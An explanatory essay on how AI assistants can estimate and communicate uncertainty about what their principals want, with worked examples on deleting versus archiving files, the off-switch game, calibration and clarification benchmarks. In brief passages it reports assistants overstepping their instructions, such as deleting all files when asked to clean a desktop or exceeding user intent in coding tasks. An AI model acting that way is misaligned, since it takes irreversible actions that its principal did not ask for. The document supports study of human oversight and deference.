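# Communicating an AI system's uncertainty about what its principal wants

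## The assistant, its principal and what has to be communicated

People who give instructions to an AI assistant seldom spell out everything they want, so the assistant infers the rest, sometimes wrongly. Communicating *preference uncertainty* means telling people how unsure the system is about what they want, early and clearly enough that they can step in before a wrong guess does damage. Preference uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about facts or about the system's own skill. An assistant may know the contents of every file in a folder and be able to move or delete any of them, without knowing whether the person wants them moved or deleted.

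An AI system's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, and its *overseer* is whoever can correct, approve or stop it. Often one person fills both roles, but not always. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical account of assistants that act on their own initiative, considers a vendor that operates an agent for a customer. The customer can withdraw the agent's authority to act, while the vendor can shut it down. An engineer at the vendor who receives a message about the customer's wishes can therefore halt the agent, but probably cannot say what the customer meant. If the principal is an organisation, its members may also want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, drew on voting theory to argue that people who share a robot may misstate their preferences to sway it. The basic difficulty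 arises even with a single, honest principal.

### One request, two readings

Suppose a principal writes "clear the old drafts out of the shared folder". The principal may want the drafts permanently deleted, or may want them moved to an archive, out of the way. This is an *underspecified request*, an instruction that could have more than one intended outcome even with the available context. The assistant's *belief over goals* is the probabilities it assigns to the things its principal may want.

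Bayes' rule governs how such a belief should change with evidence. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply it to assistants built on language models. In words:

new belief in a goal ∝ old belief in that goal × probability that a person with that goal would act or write this way

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; a final division makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the assistant starts with 0.5 on each reading, and that 35% of people who want files deleted would phrase the request in these words, compared with 15% of people who want them archived, because people who want archiving more often mention an archive. Multiplying each share by 0.5 gives 0.175 and 0.075, which add up to 0.25. Dividing each product by that total gives 0.7 for "delete them" and 0.3 for "move them to an archive". The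 assistant can update on later evidence in the same way, so finding an empty subfolder named "Archive" would raise the probability of the archiving reading.

Nobody can list every wish a person might have, so a working system has to approximate the list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a few candidate intents in plain words (five, in their question-answering test) and score how well each fits the conversation.

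The update also depends on the assumed link between goals and behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example in which that link fails. A person and a robot build one of two block shapes together, and the robot learns the person's goal only from the person's moves. For the shape the person wants, placing a block at the side is the single best move. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. A block at the side therefore favours the wanted shape by two to one, and no available move favours it more. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 on the wanted shape, that move raises it to about 0.46, and the robot builds the wrong one. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds on the wrong shape, nothing the person does can prevent this. The paper's remedy is a robot that interprets the person's moves as deliberate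 signals. The assistant with the drafts, at 0.7 for deletion, is also just above the two-thirds threshold. A principal who wanted an archive and could see that 0.7 would at least know that a two-to-one hint is too weak to change the outcome.

### What each choice is worth

The assistant cannot decide what to do from its belief alone, because some mistakes are worse than others. Deleting scores +10 if the principal meant deletion and −40 if not. Archiving scores +10 if the principal meant archiving and +6 if the principal meant deletion, since the files still take up space. Asking scores +8 whatever the answer, which is 10 for then taking the right action minus 2 for the principal's time.

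| Choice | Principal meant "delete" (0.7) | Principal meant "archive" (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| Archive | +6 | +10 | 7.2 |
| Ask first | +8 | +8 | 8 |

For deletion the sum is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = 7 − 12 = −5. For archiving it is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2. Acting on the most likely reading is therefore by far the worst of the three choices. Asking is only slightly better than archiving, and if the penalty for asking were 3 instead of 2, archiving without asking would be better.

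Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general rule: the assistant asks only if asking is worth more than acting, after counting the drawbacks of both. They contrast this with the common practice of asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold, which ignores how bad a mistake would be. If an assistant is evenly split between two equally good archive folders, its uncertainty is as high as it can be for two options, but it has no reason to ask.

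The message "I understand that you want the old drafts deleted" accurately reports the assistant's most likely reading, but an assistant with a belief of 0.99 in that reading could send the same sentence. At 0.99, deletion would be a sound choice, with an expected payoff of 9.5. At 0.7, the overseer needs to know that archiving may be what is wanted, roughly how likely that is, and that deletion cannot be undone. The message leaves all of this out, and the overseer cannot tell from its wording that anything is missing.

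OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a case similar to the drafts example among its cases of misaligned goals. A user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In another example, a user explicitly asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant still points out that deletion is hard to undo, proposes archiving instead, and asks whether the user agrees. More generally, OpenAI instructs agents facing unclear goals to keep the expected irreversible damage from a misunderstanding low.

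Models do not reliably follow such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than its predecessor, though still at a low absolute rate. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured something nearer to the drafts problem. A simulated user opened with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wanted a particular toy excavator. The assistant could then talk with the user for any number of turns before committing to a task. After each turn, the researchers had it rank fifteen candidate tasks, one of them correct. When they committed, the fourteen models ranked the correct task first 22% of the time on average in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, and people in the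 same setting reached 48%. GPT-5.4 usually committed within about two turns. These figures probably understate what current assistants can do, because newer models have since replaced the tested models, which Dai and colleagues ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting where they could.

Dai and colleagues also sorted the failures of the models that gave usable confidence scores. Some assistants were "confidently wrong" when they committed to a task, and others were "honestly uncertain". Both kinds settled on the wrong task, but the difference matters to an overseer beforehand, because an honestly uncertain assistant can warn that it is unsure.

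### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer

The formal setting for most of this work is the *assistance game*, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined as a game between a human, the principal, and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible rewards and learns from what the human does. Unlike the employees in economists' principal-agent models, the robot has no desires of its own and needs no incentives, so the only obstacle is missing information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is an optimal joint strategy that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the reward. This makes the robot's belief the thing worth communicating, because in the idealised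 game an overseer who knew that belief and the current state would know everything about the past that bears on what the robot should do next.

A simpler game shows why a robot in this position would let a human intervene at all. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, the robot has three options. It can carry out an action at once, it can announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off, or it can switch itself off. The action is worth some amount U to the human, and being off is worth zero. The human knows U and the robot does not. A rational human lets the action proceed when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting keeps the gains and cuts out the losses. Compared with the robot's next best option, waiting gains

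min { E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

that is, the smaller of the gains the robot expects from good cases and the losses it expects from bad ones. The quantity is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to both signs of U. For deleting the drafts the two terms are 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 40 = 12, so announcing the deletion and waiting is worth 7 more than doing nothing, which is itself better than deleting at once. A robot that was certain about U would gain nothing by waiting.

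Before subtracting anything for the principal's time, saying "I am about to delete these, stop me if that is wrong" scores 7, while asking "delete or archive?" scores 10. If the principal wanted the drafts archived, a veto saves them from deletion but leaves them in the folder. Deference gives the human the last word, but how much good that does depends on what the human has been able to learn and say.

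The human's competence matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a human who sometimes errs, and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones, but not when the robot is confident and the human presses the switch more or less at random. The formula treats the human's ability to judge actions as fixed, but a good message could plausibly improve it, since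 a human who understands that deletion is irreversible will press the switch in more of the right cases.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a version of the result for robots that learn a person's utility from stated preferences. When the person is imperfectly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about that utility instead of relying on a single best estimate. These results assume that the human knows what the action is worth. When human and machine each hold private information, deferring is not always best.

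In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, so more doubt is not always safer. They warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. Matching uncertainty to evidence is close to *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the statements a calibrated assistant makes with 70% confidence, 70% are right. In the drafts example, an assistant that assigned a probability of 0.99 where 0.7 was warranted would calculate an expected value of 9.5 for deletion, delete without asking, and lose 5 on average. An assistant that assigned 0.7 where 0.99 was warranted would ask a question worth 8 when deletion would have earned 9.5 on average. The two errors are not equally harmful, and deletion becomes worth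 the risk at a break-even probability between 0.7 and 0.99.

### What an overseer can do with a message

An overseer who receives a message about the system's uncertainty can ignore it, investigate, answer, correct the system or stop it. Each response requires different information. To investigate, the overseer has to know where to look, which for the drafts means having a list of the files at risk. Only someone who knows what the principal wants can answer, and answering is easier when the message lists the alternatives. Stopping the system requires the least knowledge, but the overseer still needs a reason for suspicion and enough time to act before the files disappear.

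Correction happens after the action, so it depends on whether the action can be undone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a user's corrections separately from answers to questions. When their simulated users could easily correct a reply, their assistant asked fewer questions, because a wrong first attempt drew out the same information as a question. This approach suits archiving a draft, since the principal can ask for its deletion later, but it does not suit deleting one.

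Ignoring a message can be sensible when little is at stake, but it can also become a habit. OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could lead users to approve everything automatically. The value of a message therefore depends on the choice it leads to. An overseer gains nothing from being able to recite "70% delete" if they then approve the deletion without thinking. Remembering only "might want these back, can't undo" is enough if it leads them to reply "archive them".

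Weather forecasters have long faced a similar task: conveying a computed range of possibilities to people who then decide whether to board up a house or leave town. Researchers have tested in controlled experiments how readers understand and act on the words, numbers and maps that forecasters use. They have run far fewer experiments in which people see a machine's belief about their own wishes, so forecast research is a natural place to look for evidence on how a message about those wishes might go wrong.

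## How uncertainty about wishes differs from uncertainty about events

Unlike a storm, a wish may not exist until someone asks about it. How much of the research on forecasts applies to wishes depends on such differences, and on separating uncertainty about wishes from other kinds of uncertainty that can lead a system to display the same number.

### Facts, competence and disagreement

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, write part of the separation as a formula. Let x be the conversation so far, t a task the user may have in mind, and y what the assistant produces next. For a finite list of tasks,

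P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) · P(t | x)

where the sum runs over the tasks. An assistant that knows how to delete and how to archive has almost no doubt in P(y | t), so its hesitation over the old drafts comes from P(t | x), the 0.7 and 0.3. If it knew that the principal wanted an archive but could not tell which folder was the archive, the hesitation would come from P(y | t) instead. A question that looks factual can still hide doubt about the asker. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries, and Kirchhof and colleagues cite a count that found ambiguities like this in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries.

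Facts also serve as evidence about wishes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of language, from underspecification, which depends on what the context supplies. In its example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or passing it on. A standing rule to pay small bills would resolve the underspecification without changing the instruction.

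Uncertainty about wishes is hardest to separate from uncertainty about facts when the wish rests on a mistake. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a test of how well assistants infer what users believe, a programmer sees an error about a missing module, concludes that a package is absent, and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The problem is actually which software environment is active, so reinstalling will not help. The programmer does want the package reinstalled, but would stop wanting it after learning this. An assistant that reported 99% confidence in this wish would be correct but would not help the programmer. It does better to explain the problem and check whether the programmer still wants the package reinstalled.

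In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has agents report doubt about their competence separately from doubt about the request. The two are hard to tell apart after a failure. Suppose a principal asks for a warmer cover letter and rejects three drafts. The rejections don't show whether the assistant misjudged what "warmer" means to this person or understood the request and wrote badly. Showing the principal someone else's letter that most readers find warm would help, because if the principal likes it, the assistant understood the request but wrote badly.

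An assistant with several principals can know exactly what each one wants and still face a conflict between them. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on home assistants that act unprompted, points out that not knowing one resident's taste, not knowing who is in the room, and knowing that residents disagree may all lead to similar-looking predictions. The assistant can learn a resident's taste by asking her, but it needs a compromise or a house rule to settle a known conflict.

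Some apparent conflicts are misunderstandings. Two managers may both ask for "helpful" summaries, one meaning informative and the other emotionally supportive. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the human ratings that developers use to train language models, uses the word "helpful" to show how people can disagree because they read a question differently. Each manager would answer consistently, so asking the same question again would not expose the misunderstanding.

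An estimate of what one principal wants can also rest on data about other people. The 0.7 for the drafts came from the shares of people who would phrase a request in a certain way, but for a principal known to keep everything, the right figure might be 0.1. An and colleagues suggest that an assistant should say when it is relying mostly on other users' patterns, since "72% confident" leaves that out.

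### Reducible or not depends on whether the assistant can ask

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from unclear data and cannot be reduced. An overseer could use this distinction to decide when to investigate. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the distinction breaks down once a system can hold a conversation.

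Kirchhof and colleagues' argument implies that the assistant's uncertainty about the drafts can be called either aleatoric or epistemic. It is aleatoric because the assistant has only one sentence to go on when the request arrives, and more training could not extract a wish that the sentence does not contain. It is epistemic because the assistant can write back, and the reply will probably settle the matter. The two descriptions differ only in whether they include the next turn of the conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt a conclusion that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen reached for engineering in 2009, that uncertainty is reducible until the agent decides to stop asking, irreducible from then on, and reducible again if the agent thinks of a new question. The label therefore depends on what the modeller intends to reduce.

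Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways even for settings without a conversation. Suppose a learner has two remaining hypotheses, one that predicts "yes" with certainty and one that predicts "no" with certainty. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the hypotheses disagree would call it maximal, while those who count the remaining hypotheses would call it close to zero. An assistant unsure whether its principal wants deletion or archiving is in much the same position. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have also been hard to separate in practice. In tests that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

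Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the terms remain useful, for instance in choosing which data to collect during training. An and colleagues, writing a year later, still rely on the distinction. They want an assistant to ask when it lacks data about a resident, and to stop asking when it has seen the resident's choices keep changing from one evening to the next, because there may be no stable preference to find. The two positions are compatible if one specifies what the assistant can do to resolve its uncertainty. It can settle what to do with the drafts by asking the principal one question while she is at her desk, but not if she is on a flight and the folder has to be clear tonight. Telling an overseer that one reply from her would settle the matter is more useful than calling the uncertainty "epistemic".

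For simplicity, Kirchhof and colleagues also assume that the true answer stays fixed during the conversation. That is harmless when the question is about a film's release date, but it can fail when the question is about what someone wants, because asking her can change what she wants.

### Wishes that take shape in the asking

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. In one experiment, gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas considered two bets. The safe bet gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When asked to choose a bet, the gamblers split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which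 they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

Slovic's explanation is that prices and winnings are in the same unit, so naming a price draws attention to the size of the win. When some of the prizes were dinners and cinema passes instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists' attempts to eliminate the effect mostly failed until market experiments did so with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to be consistent, but a single request to an assistant provides none of those conditions.

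Public decisions show the same pattern. In a road-safety problem, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. An assistant could therefore infer opposite wishes from the same organisation, depending on whether it asked "which plan?" or "how much would you spend?"

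Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgery. A principal who has kept an archive for ten years probably knows what should happen to old drafts. In a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask whether people sometimes build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

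People often start writing and design tasks with half-formed wishes. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft wrong, and requests "maybe a unique tone?" When the assistant asks which tone, the user does not know. The user has to see one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant before realising that the essay should be restrained but still revealing. The writing tool *DimSteer* (2026) relies on the same tendency, since a writer may realise they want a warmer message only after seeing warmth offered as a control.

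Kim and colleagues model what a user wants as a set of wishes the user has already formed, plus a set of refinements the user would accept if they came up. The user can state only the wishes already formed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in this model the assistant can only help the user discover what they were already disposed to want. Someone with no initial direction may construct a wish entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result.

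A person can also be torn between known options. Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, imagine a robot carrying coffee over either Alice's keyboard or her headphones. Alice values both and only slightly prefers the route over the headphones. The robot could be certain that Alice is hesitant, which differs from being unsure what she thinks. The paper's system asks people how confident they are in each choice, but it must first learn what each person means by "confident".

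Showing someone a guess about what they wish for may change the wish if it isn't yet settled, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. In Goizueta Business School's *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, Jesse Bockstedt describes experiments in which people saw a predicted rating before trying a product. They reported liking the product more if the prediction was high and less if it was low, even when the predictions were random.

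### Who is reading

A principal who already knows what she wants can check the assistant's estimate against the right answer, which the reader of a forecast cannot do until the event is decided. If she wants the drafts archived and sees "delete, 70%", she learns nothing new about her wish, but she does learn that the assistant has misunderstood her and is leaning towards something irreversible. She hardly needs the number, since seeing deletion ranked first is reason enough to intervene, whether the proper figure was 0.6 or 0.9.

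An engineer at the vendor does not know what the customer meant, so they read the same display much more like a forecast. They must decide from the probability and the stakes whether to halt the agent, and an inflated figure does real damage in this case. A principal with a half-formed wish falls somewhere between the customer and the engineer, and may also take the figure as advice.

### What a stated 70% could be right about

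A weather forecaster can test calibration by counting how many of the days given a 70% chance of rain were wet. No later event settles what a principal wanted the way the day's weather settles a forecast.

The obvious substitute is the answer the principal gives. In the casino, an assistant that put a 50% probability on people preferring the long shot would have been well calibrated against their choices but far off against their prices. Some answers also reflect very little settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study of political opinion by Converse, in which people asked the same questions months apart gave essentially random replies on some issues. If the principal sees the assistant's guess before she answers, her answer may partly repeat it.

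Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether an answer stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and whether it predicts behaviour. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If an assistant's developer likewise counted only consistent answers, they would leave out many of the unsettled wishes that the assistant most needs to express doubt about.

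Later endorsement seems more reliable, because the principal has had time to see the consequences, but it is hard to know when to ask. Simon and colleagues (2008) studied how preferences shift while people make a decision. The shifts had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An assistant that asked for approval straight after acting could therefore get a different answer from one that waited, and it is not obvious which answer should count. People also change their minds permanently. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes evidence about a preference that is established or uncertain from evidence that is "revised", meaning that newer evidence has replaced it. If a principal rejects in March what she wanted in January, the assistant may still have understood her correctly in January.

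Regret comes closest to what an overseer wants to prevent, but it is patchy evidence. A principal who never looks for a deleted draft will never regret losing it. She also sees only what happened after the assistant's choice, whereas a forecaster can check whether it rained even on days forecast to be dry. Persuasion can also affect regret. Slovic suggests that a strong rationale might protect a patient from regretting a treatment. An assistant could likewise reduce regret by justifying its choices well, without making better ones.

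Even with a perfect measure of what users want, calibration would not be enough to judge an assistant. If 70% of users who write a certain sentence want deletion, an assistant that says "70%" to all of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those who want deletion from those who don't. An and colleagues want evaluations to cover more than calibration, including how often the assistant interrupts, what its mistakes lead to, and how easily users can correct its assumptions. Evaluators can observe these without first deciding what the principal really wanted.

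### The goal that is not on the list

Rain and no rain are the only possible outcomes of a rain forecast, but an assistant deciding whether to delete or archive a principal's drafts may have overlooked what she wants. She may want them in her own private folder, where colleagues can no longer edit them. If the assistant never thought of this, the probabilities it gives to deleting and archiving, 0.7 and 0.3, still add up to one and leave none for the third option.

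Bayes' rule makes the omission harder to notice. If only 0.35% and 0.15% of people with these two goals would phrase the request that way, instead of 35% and 15%, the result would still be 0.7 and 0.3, because the final division removes the difference in scale. But if hardly anyone with either goal would write the message, that is a sign that the real goal may be missing. An assistant that reported only the final percentages would leave out that warning.

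One repair is to reserve some probability for "something else". If the assistant reserves 0.2, the probability that the principal wants deletion falls to 0.56, and the probability that they want archiving falls to 0.24. Suppose that, in the unlisted case, deleting again scores −40, archiving scores 0, and an open question still scores 8. Deleting then has an expected payoff of −12, archiving 5.76 and asking 8, so asking's advantage over archiving grows from 0.8 to 2.24. However, the assistant may have no better basis for the 0.2 than a guess.

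Kirchhof and colleagues observe that a request with missing context, unlike a table with empty columns, has no fixed set of blanks to fill in. They would like assistants to give the smallest set of possibilities that covers all the likely ones. They also warn that a model may list possibilities common in its training data instead of those it is actually weighing. A principal who already knows what she wants can immediately notice if it is missing from the list, but a third-party overseer can't check the list this way.

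### Carrying forecast findings over

The case for applying forecast research to assistants can be set out in four steps:

1. Readers of forecasts misread a certain format.
2. The cause lies in the format and not in the weather.
3. A display of wishes in that format shares the feature responsible.
4. So readers will misread the display of wishes too.

The format might be the cone of uncertainty, which the US National Hurricane Center uses to show where a storm's centre will probably travel. People might misread it to mean that everyone outside the cone is safe.

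The best objection to step 1 is that whether people misread a display can depend on what they are asked and how new the format is to them. Shani, Rokach and colleagues, in *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations*, showed 32 engineering students 11 ways of displaying how confident a system was in a song recommendation. With a picture of a fuel gauge, students had trouble saying whether the system was confident, but no trouble saying how confident it was. A short explanation significantly improved their reading of three displays, including the one they had found hardest. A principal who sees the same display every day may soon stop making mistakes that come from unfamiliarity with it.

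Their results also bear on step 2. Students had the most difficulty with a range marked on a row of five stars, and did better when a plain line marked the same kind of range. Shani and colleagues suspect that the stars confused people by resembling an ordinary rating. The result partly supports the transfer, since students had trouble with a range that had nothing to do with weather. But it also suggests that the trouble came from what the stars reminded them of. A shape drawn on a map may likewise make people think of territory, in which case the error is specific to maps and might disappear without one.

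Step 3 is the weakest when the principal is the reader, because she can compare the display with what she already wants. Forecast graphics also need a scale, which many wishes lack. A graphic can show a range for a budget or a room temperature, but a forecast cone can't show uncertainty about whether to delete a file or archive it, because there are no values between the two.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may identify the wrong danger. A principal can reply to the system, so one exchange may clear up a misreading that a television audience, unable to reply, would act on. But if she is still forming her wish, she may adopt the goal she thinks the display recommends, and later checks would find no error because the goal would by then be hers. Extending the conclusion from events to wishes is therefore most convincing for a third-party overseer who is new to the display and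 looking at a wish that can be measured on a scale.

No published experiment appears to have expressed uncertainty about a person's wishes in a format from weather forecasting and checked whether the known misreadings recur. The nearest evidence comes from recommender systems. In a second experiment with 160 participants, Shani and colleagues found that confidence displays did not help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but the participants were judging whether films or tags suited another film or an image, not whether the system had understood their own taste. Shani and colleagues also summarise a 2003 experiment by McNee and colleagues on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, which put dice beside risky suggestions. Most users noticed the dice, and they avoided the marked films when the task called for caution and sought them out when it called for risk. This experiment came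 closer to a person's own wishes, but it did not compare the dice with the same symbol in a forecast. A suitable experiment would use the same format for a chance of rain, an assistant's belief about the reader's own request, and its belief about a stranger's request, then compare the mistakes readers make.

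## Whether language models have a reliable signal to report

An overseer who reads "delete, 70%" exactly as intended can still make the wrong decision if the 70% is a bad estimate. A language model doesn't store a table of its principal's goals, so its developer has to extract an estimate from it, and different methods can give different numbers.

### Where an estimate can come from

The simplest method is for the developer to instruct the model to write a number beside its answer showing how sure it is. This works even for commercial models that return only text. But the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number may reflect how people tend to talk about confidence and have little to do with why the model chose deletion.

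Token probabilities are closer to the choice itself. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the developer lists "1. delete" and "2. archive" and asks the model which the principal meant, the probabilities of "1" and "2" can serve as the belief over goals. However, the developer has to think of both goals beforehand, and Matsnev points out that most commercial providers do not expose these probabilities.

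Developers can also run the model several times and measure how much the results disagree. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the rationale that a model that recognises an ambiguity should spread its probability over the readings, so different readings should turn up in different samples. This reasoning fails if the model never considers archiving, because it will then plan a deletion every time and the matching results will look like certainty. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, saw this happen with trivia. For four of one model's nine mistakes and two of another's eight, three further samples all repeated the mistake.

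It also matters what the developer samples. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing interpretations of a request instead of answers to it. A model writes several clarified versions of the request, and the system groups those that mean the same thing and computes the *entropy* of the groups, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across them. Comparing answers can miss an ambiguity. "The tallest building in the world" could refer to the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, but the same building might win on both. Similarly, an assistant with the shared folder might start by listing the drafts whichever goal it inferred, so a comparison of first steps would show no disagreement. Comparing answers can also make a clear question look ambiguous, because a model may answer differently when the question is reworded.

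The best version of this method scored 63.3 for detecting ambiguity on three collections of ambiguous questions, against 60.9 for the best method that compared answers. The score (AUROC) is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing scores 50. Comparing interpretations takes much less computation, but neither method is accurate enough for an overseer to rely on.

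### What a question is worth in bits

A developer who has a belief over goals can calculate how much a particular question should reduce the uncertainty. Lindley proposed the standard measure, *expected information gain*, in 1956, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) recounts. For a question q about the goal G, with possible answers a,

gain(q) = H(G) − Σ P(a | q) · H(G | q, a)

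H is the entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty before the answer, and the sum is the average uncertainty after it.

If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the principal wanting deletion and 0.3 to archiving, its entropy is 0.88 bits. A clear and honest answer to "delete or archive?" would remove all of that uncertainty, so the assistant would gain 0.88 bits by asking. It would gain nothing by asking "Shall I start now?" if people with either goal would answer the same way.

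"Do you still need any of these?" falls in between. Suppose 80% of people who want archiving would say yes, as would 20% of people who want deletion. The chance of a yes is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. A yes lowers the probability that the person wants deletion to 0.37, which has an entropy of 0.95 bits, and a no raises it to 0.90, which has an entropy of 0.46 bits. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.65 bits, so the question gains about 0.24 bits. After a yes, the assistant is more uncertain than before, even though the answer has corrected its lean toward deletion. An overseer watching a single uncertainty figure would see it rise and might think the exchange had gone badly.

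Information gain also does not account for the stakes. With the payoffs used earlier, deletion is worth the risk only above a probability of about 0.93, so the assistant should archive the drafts after either answer to this question. The question yields 0.24 bits but does not change the decision, and the penalty of 2 for the principal's time lowers the expected payoff from 7.2 to 5.2. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain matches the true advantage of asking over acting only under restrictive assumptions, including that penalties are zero and acting reveals nothing.

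Nobody can compute the sum for most requests, because it covers every goal the principal might have and every reply they might give. *CLAIM* (2026) approximates it by having several models answer a request before and after a simulated reply, then measuring how much the entropy of their answers drops. This method relies on comparing answers, so it is vulnerable to the problems Nahum and colleagues found with such comparisons.

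Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoided the sum by training a small model to ask clarifying questions, rewarding it when the replies raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. On simulated retail and airline customer-service tasks, an agent succeeded 15.4% of the time without this model and 17.8% with it, using 1.3 clarification turns per task. With the untrained version of the model, the agent used 4.2 turns and succeeded 14.9% of the time. However, the training requires knowing the user's true goal, and it teaches the model to ask better questions but not to give an overseer a figure for its uncertainty.

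### Reporting doubt about the request separately

Matsnev separates doubt about the request from doubt about competence simply by asking the agent for both. At each step the agent writes two numbers between 0 and 1, with a short explanation of each:

- *Action confidence* is how likely the next action is to make progress, given how the agent currently understands the task.
- *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the request settles everything, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.

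The agent writes its request uncertainty before choosing an action. If the figure is 0.5 or higher, it has to ask for clarification.

To test the method, Matsnev removed information from half the tasks in two existing benchmarks. In WebShop-Clarification, where the agent buys a product from a simulated shop, the shortened requests keep the type of product and the price limit but omit details such as colour. In ALFWorld-Clarification, a text-based household simulation, they omit either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asks about a shortened request receives the full version. Matsnev ran five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B) and compared the method with two baselines in which the agent reports only one confidence figure. The agent keeps a record of its past figures in the Uncertainty-Aware Memory baseline but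 not in ReAct+UE.

The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned shortened tasks) with recall (the share of shortened tasks on which it asked):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Average over five models | ReAct+UE | Uncertainty-Aware Memory | Two separate figures | Asking every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, ALFWorld-Clarification | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
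| F1, WebShop-Clarification | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

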